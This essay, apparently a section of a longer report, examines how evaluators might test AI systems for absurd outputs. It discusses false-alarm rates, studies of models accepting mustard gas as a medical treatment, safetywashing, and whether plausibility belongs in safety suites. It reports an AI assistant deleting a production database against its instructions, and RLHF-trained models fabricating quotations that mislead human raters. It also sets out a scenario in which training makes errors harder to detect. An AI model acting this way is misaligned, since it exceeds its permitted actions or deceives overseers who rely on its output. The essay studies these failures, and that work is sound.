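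A model that scores low on probabilities may still have the relevant knowledge. Lepori and colleagues examined models' internal activity as they processed sentences, including some from the same source as the parking ticket pairs. They subtracted the activity for an impossible sentence from the activity for a similar possible one, averaged the differences over many pairs, and used the result to classify new pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method separated the categories as well as probabilities did, and sometimes much better. However, it requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside evaluators rarely have.

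Asking a model a separate, direct question may be a simpler way to use that knowledge. This usually worked when Wu and colleagues tried it on models that had detected SaliTrap's traps but complied anyway. The result supports asking a judge about each part of a plan separately, but it does not show how often a judge would wrongly reject a sound plan.

### Why most flags can be wrong

False alarms matter because absurd outputs are rare. Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are absurd, and a check catches 90% of the absurd outputs but wrongly flags 3% of the others. The check produces 0.90 × 50 = 45 correct flags and 0.03 × 9,950 ≈ 299 false alarms, so about 13% of its flags are correct.

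A test set can hide this problem. If half of 10,000 test outputs were absurd, the same check would correctly flag 4,500 and wrongly flag 150, so 97% of its flags would be right.

A stricter severity threshold or a second check can reduce the number of sound outputs flagged by mistake. In the table, the stricter threshold ignores grade 1 and catches 60% of the absurd outputs while flagging 0.2% of the sound ones. The second check covers only outputs that the first flagged and confirms 80% of the correct flags. All the rates are invented.

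| Method | Correct flags | Missed absurd outputs | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 45 | 5 | 299 | 13% |
| Stricter severity threshold | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| Second check that confirms 10% of the false alarms | 36 | 14 | 30 | 55% |
| Second check that confirms 70% of the false alarms | 36 | 14 | 209 | 15% |

The last row shows what could happen if the second judge is closely related to the first and wrongly flags the same outputs as strange. Adding this judge loses nine correct flags and hardly improves the accuracy of the rest. The errors of a current source or a person with local knowledge are more likely to differ from the first judge's.

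People can also review all 344 original flags. At one minute each, this would take 5.7 hours. It would cost about $200 at the rate Li and colleagues paid, or $4.50 for each absurd output found. Reading all 10,000 outputs would take 167 hours and cost more than $5,800.

The number of flags is a poor estimate of the number of absurd outputs. Here the check flags 3.4% of outputs when only 0.5% are absurd. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the false alarm rate from the share of outputs flagged, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. This gives (0.03435 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) = 0.005, or 0.5%. But if the evaluator had measured the false alarm rate as 3.4% instead of 3%, the estimate would be about 4 absurd outputs per 10,000 instead of 50.

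Misses are also hard to measure, because only five of the more than 9,600 unflagged outputs are absurd. A person who read 500 of the unflagged outputs would probably find no misses. The evaluator could instead plant known absurd outputs, much as Axon's optional setting plants errors in police reports. The check may catch planted outputs more easily than real ones, so the measured miss rate could be too low.

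### What to publish

Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of such a check, because a check that never flagged anything would be right on 99.5% of the 10,000 outputs. A useful report on the party planner could contain the following entries, shown here with invented results.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Frame | Practical plans for families in Norway, with the planner's full instructions attached |
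| Kinds of fit | Physical and situational, but not historical |
| Misses | 20 of 200 planted absurd plans |
| False alarms | 30 of 1,000 sound plans |
| Consistency across repeats | Same verdict five times in a row for 94% of plans |
| Sound but surprising plans | 24 of 100 wrongly flagged |

The last entry shows that this check often rejects unusual plans that would work, such as sausages in the snow. This weakness isn't visible in the overall false alarm rate of 3%. The report should also give the number of cases behind each rate. With 30 false alarms in 1,000 sound plans, the true rate could reasonably be from 2% to 4.3%, or about 200 to 420 false alarms in the earlier example.

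A plausibility check should report results for each kind of fit separately, because an average can hide large differences. Overall, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided more of SaliTrap's traps than GPT-5.5 did. But on traps where a tool lacked a property the plan needed, GPT-5.5 avoided 52.8% and Opus 4.7 only 30.3%.

When developers update a check, they should also publish how many verdicts became right and how many became wrong. Wu and colleagues show, for changes to a model's instructions, that the gain in a score is the share of cases fixed minus the share newly broken. If an update fixes 60 verdicts in 1,000 and breaks 50, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the new check misjudges 50 outputs that the old one judged correctly.

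## Should plausibility be tested as part of safety?

Absurd outputs become a safety matter when a person or a machine acts on them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, although its instructions forbade this. Most harm suites consist of dangerous requests, so they would probably not have exposed the fault. Rabanser and colleagues argue that safety evaluation has largely measured whether models comply with harmful requests, and less often what happens when an agent fails at a legitimate task.

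### Medical trials of mustard gas

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, gave language models medical evidence that no sensible reader would believe. They started with 203 questions that experts had answered from randomised trials. Each question asks whether an outcome, such as the number of deaths, is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and comes with reports of the relevant trials, usually one to three. They then had GPT-5 mini replace the name of the treatment throughout the question and the reports.

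| Replacement | Example | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word | Blirbex | The model has never met the word |
| Real treatment | Penicillin | It usually treats something else |
| Everyday object | Bowling ball | It is not a treatment |
| Poison or illegal drug | Mustard gas | It is dangerous |

Nine models answered the 809 altered questions, among them Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and several versions of Llama. They could choose "uncertain" instead of one of the three answers. Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the altered questions than for the originals. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, even though the treatments now included bowling balls and mustard gas. Even when the instructions encouraged scepticism, for every model the replacements raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13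 percentage points on average. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters did about as badly as much smaller ones.

Mo and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for signs of doubt in the models' written reasoning. When the models had no trial reports, often more than 80% of their answers about everyday objects showed some awareness of a problem, but most of it was indirect. For example, one model supposed that a SIM card might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. This awareness dropped sharply once the models had the reports. With poisons, the models showed little awareness even without the reports, and with them, up to 80% of outputs showed no hesitation.

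To see how the doubt fades, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell everyday objects from treatments using the internal activity of Qwen 2.5, a small open model. They then applied it to the word "toaster" as it recurred in the false trial reports. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled the word as a treatment, but it did not when the word appeared the same way in unrelated medical sentences. The test covered only one word in one model, but the result is consistent with the written reasoning, which sometimes starts with a doubt and then drops it.

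The results need careful interpretation. Accepting "blirbex" is not a mistake, since new drugs often have names like that. The question also begins "Given these studies", so a model could reasonably treat it as a reading exercise and give whatever answer the reports support. In 46% of the original questions, the trials found no difference, so a model that follows the evidence does not recommend the poison, though it fails to warn about it.

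The study is still good evidence that a system can have relevant knowledge but follow a document that contradicts it. Google's AI Overviews had a similar weakness when they repeated a joke about glue. A medical assistant that searches the web could likewise repeat claims from a forged trial to a user who might be ill.

Warnings did not help much in tests on two small models. Mo and colleagues either had another model flag the implausible evidence or asked the tested model for its own answer before showing it the reports. Both methods raised awareness and slightly increased uncertainty, but the models still tended to follow the evidence. A plausibility check that only passes a warning back to the same model may therefore achieve little, so the check needs to be able to withhold the answer.

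### Failures without a goal

Much safety research concerns AI systems that competently pursue a goal their makers did not intend. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) considers whether a capable system might instead fail by "taking nonsensical actions that do not further any goal". Such failures would be more like industrial accidents than plots. If they are common, safety testers have reason to look for senseless as well as hostile behaviour.

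The researchers asked each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Total error is bias² + variance, and "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

For example, an agent might have to stock a café without a stove, with each run scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, its error is 1 − *p*, its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The table shows three invented agents after ten runs each.

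| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Absurd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 120 raw eggs every time | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Orders the eggs twice and a sensible stock eight times | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% | Yes |
| Orders slightly too little bread twice and a sensible stock eight times | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% | No |

Error-incoherence therefore does not measure absurdity. It is zero for the agent that always orders eggs, which is the worst of the three, and it cannot distinguish occasional orders of eggs from occasional shortages of bread. It is also not the opposite of internal coherence, which concerns the parts of a single output. As the example shows, error-incoherence can rise while a system improves, because it is a share of the remaining error.

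Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy.

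The study supports testing for accidents, but it doesn't measure how often absurd ones occur. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers saw no serious mismatch between what developers trained for and what those developers wanted. They expect bias to dominate as models improve where there is such a mismatch, and conclude that research on badly specified goals has become relatively more important.

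Distinguishing bias from variance helps in choosing a remedy, because averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number but does not reduce bias. If the second agent in the table drafted five orders and placed the most common one, it would rarely order the eggs. The first agent would still order them, and only a check that accounts for the missing stove could stop it.

### Will better models solve the problem anyway?

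Some failures are becoming rarer. The best models now answer nearly all the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. If this continues, a new category of safety test might be out of date soon after evaluators agree on it.

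But reliability has improved more slowly than ability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of agent tasks. They measured whether each agent behaved the same way on repeated runs, handled rewording and faulty tools, and could predict when it was likely to fail. Gains in accuracy had brought only small gains on these measures. None of the measures tests for absurdity, but the result is a reason not to assume that everything improves together. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were no better at identifying that a difference between groups mattered.

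The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and gives an absurd answer to one in 10,000, or 100 a day. If the rate falls to one in 50,000 while traffic grows to ten million requests a day, the number of absurd answers doubles to 200.

Models are improving, and the car wash question will not stay difficult for long, which is a good reason not to build an elaborate test around the mistakes of this year's models. It is a weaker reason not to measure absurd outputs at all, because without a measurement nobody would know whether they had disappeared.

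### Would ordinary progress pass for safety?

A developer could train a larger model, report that it makes fewer senseless suggestions, and advertise this as an advance in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice and measured how many safety benchmarks make it easy.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and used it as each model's capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, reversing the safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average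 correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
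| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked models' general ability. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date. A plausibility benchmark would probably have been among those most closely correlated with general ability, partly because the 12 tests used to measure ability included HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Physical IQA, which are themselves tests of common sense.

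Later work shares this concern but has not resolved it. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety and described the relationship between capability scores and safety as poorly understood. They recommend reporting capability, behaviour under pressure and openness about governance separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

This objection is a reason to deny a developer credit for safety research when a test correlates with general ability, but it doesn't justify releasing a model that gives senseless medical advice. Similarly, a car inspector checks the brakes to decide whether the car may go on the road, regardless of whether they work because of a special safety programme or because all the parts have improved.

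Ren and colleagues also show how the choice of measure can reduce the problem. They compared two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy itself, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of the mismatch alone had a correlation of 20.1%. An evaluator could similarly report what share of a model's mistakes are absurd. Suppose an older model makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers, 20 of them absurd, and a newer one makes 50, 10 of them absurd. The newer model gives half as many absurd answers, but the absurd share of its mistakes has risen from 10% to 20% because general progress has removed ordinary mistakes faster than absurd ones. Evaluators should publish both the number of absurd answers and their share of mistakes, because a developer could also lower the share by letting the model make more mistakes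 that are believable.

### Is visible nonsense the lesser danger?

Readers catch absurd errors, such as the one in the police report about a frog, more easily than believable ones. It is therefore reasonable for evaluators with limited time to look for believable errors first.

When people read a system's output, they are likely to miss more of its believable mistakes than its absurd ones. For example, if a system makes 100 mistakes of each kind, and readers overlook 2% of the absurd ones and 40% of the believable ones, 2 absurd mistakes and 40 believable ones get through. But if an agent places orders or deletes files with nobody watching, all 200 get through, including the absurd ones.

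Readers are also less dependable than the argument assumes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants in an AI-assisted labelling task were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The experiment concerned mistakes in general, so it does not show that people let implausible output through, but reading a draft carefully also takes effort.

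An absurd mistake can also be a sign of a fault that produces believable ones, as in the frog example. Absurd mistakes are easier to find because a rater doesn't need an answer key, but a developer who fixes only the absurd sentence leaves the fault in place.

### Could training for plausibility make errors more convincing?

Developers tend to train towards whatever they measure. A model trained to avoid absurd answers may learn to give correct ones, but it may instead learn to make errors that nobody notices. In that case, training would replace harmless errors with dangerous ones while the plausibility score improved.

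Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, which imitates people's ratings. The researchers applied it to two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another that wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output.

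| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their output more often. Before the training, the story model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and its arguments could switch from supporting one answer to supporting the other. Afterwards, it invented neat quotations and statistics, and people lost the signs they had used to recognise its errors.

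A later attempt to reproduce part of the result failed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the original software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was not given the stories. When they gave the full stories to both the model being trained and the reward model, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose. They repeated only the version with general preferences, and did not repeat the tests on people.

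The version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that developers with less computing power also shorten texts, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. The critique still weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. A narrower claim remains, that a model may learn to persuade when neither it nor its judge can find out what is true.

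That narrower claim is the one that matters for plausibility, because a plausibility judge is designed to work without an answer key, much like a reward model without access to the story. Training against its verdicts would recreate the conditions that Chandna and colleagues criticised as unrealistic.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are absurd and 60 are wrong but believable. After training against a plausibility judge, it gives 5 absurd answers and 95 believable wrong ones. Its plausibility score has risen from 96% to 99.5%, but its accuracy is still 90%, and readers now face 35 more errors that are hard to spot. A developer who published only the plausibility score would be presenting a more dangerous model as an improvement.

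Evaluators can guard against this by measuring factual accuracy on the same answers and by keeping some judges and test items out of training. Filtering finished outputs is less risky than training because it does not change the model. But a service that regenerates an answer until it passes the check also selects for answers that get past the check.

### Three places for the check

Evaluators could test plausibility in a safety suite, include it in tests of reliability and capability, or leave the testing to the companies that build products.

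| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety suite | The result can influence whether a developer releases a model | An average hides it, and general progress can look like safety work |
| Reliability or capability evaluation | It already uses ordinary tasks, repeated and reworded | A score for success does not separate absurd failures from dull ones |
| Product testing | The tester knows the product's instructions, stock and customers | Outsiders seldom see the results |

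A safety suite is a good place to test for absurd outputs that can hurt someone, such as the petrol advice or a trial of mustard gas, but not for merely implausible ones, such as a picture of Vikings with a mobile phone. If evaluators counted that picture as a safety failure, readers would have reason to take the other failures less seriously. People also disagree about much of what counts as common sense, and a safety verdict that depends on the raters' views of good manners would be hard to defend.

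Reliability evaluation is closer to the problem, but the usual measures are not enough on their own. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The agent that orders eggs every time fails every run, so it also scores 1.

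Rabanser and colleagues' framework could include plausibility in its safety score. A judge model checks each task against a list of constraints, such as not deleting data, and grades each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). An evaluator could add "no action that defeats the purpose of the task" to the list. Suppose an agent breaks this rule in 20 of 1,000 tasks, 15 times with low severity, 4 times with medium and once with high. The average severity is (15 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.5 + 1)/20, or about 0.34, and the safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.34, or 99.3%. The score is high even though the agent did serious damage once. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall average because averaging hides rare disasters.

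Product testers are the only testers who know that the café has no stove. They also have the full instructions, and Jo's experiments showed how much these can change a model's answers. But a company has little reason to publish its embarrassing failures, and a customer who wants to compare two models before buying cannot use tests that another company ran in private.

The three places therefore suit different parts of the work. Reliability evaluators could count absurd outputs on ordinary tasks and pass those with serious consequences to the people who decide on safety. Product teams could add the constraints that only they know.

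### How official documents classify such failures

International documents already count unreliable behaviour among the risks of AI, though not always under the name of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three groups, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both reliability problems and a possible loss of control over AI. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives fabricated information as an example of a reliability problem. An agent that invents a colleague called Sarah therefore falls into the same group of safety risks as an agent that escapes its operators' control.

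NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, by contrast, lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system, and treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the rest. Safety concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment. An order for useless eggs would be a failure of validity, because the system did not do what the café needed, while advice to pour petrol on a fire would be a failure of both validity and safety.

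NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI lists 12 risks. The closest to implausibility is confabulation, which means confidently presenting false content and also includes outputs that contradict themselves or stray from the request. Napoleon's telephone call fits that description well, but three hundred polite emails about an office move do not, because each email could be accurate and relevant.
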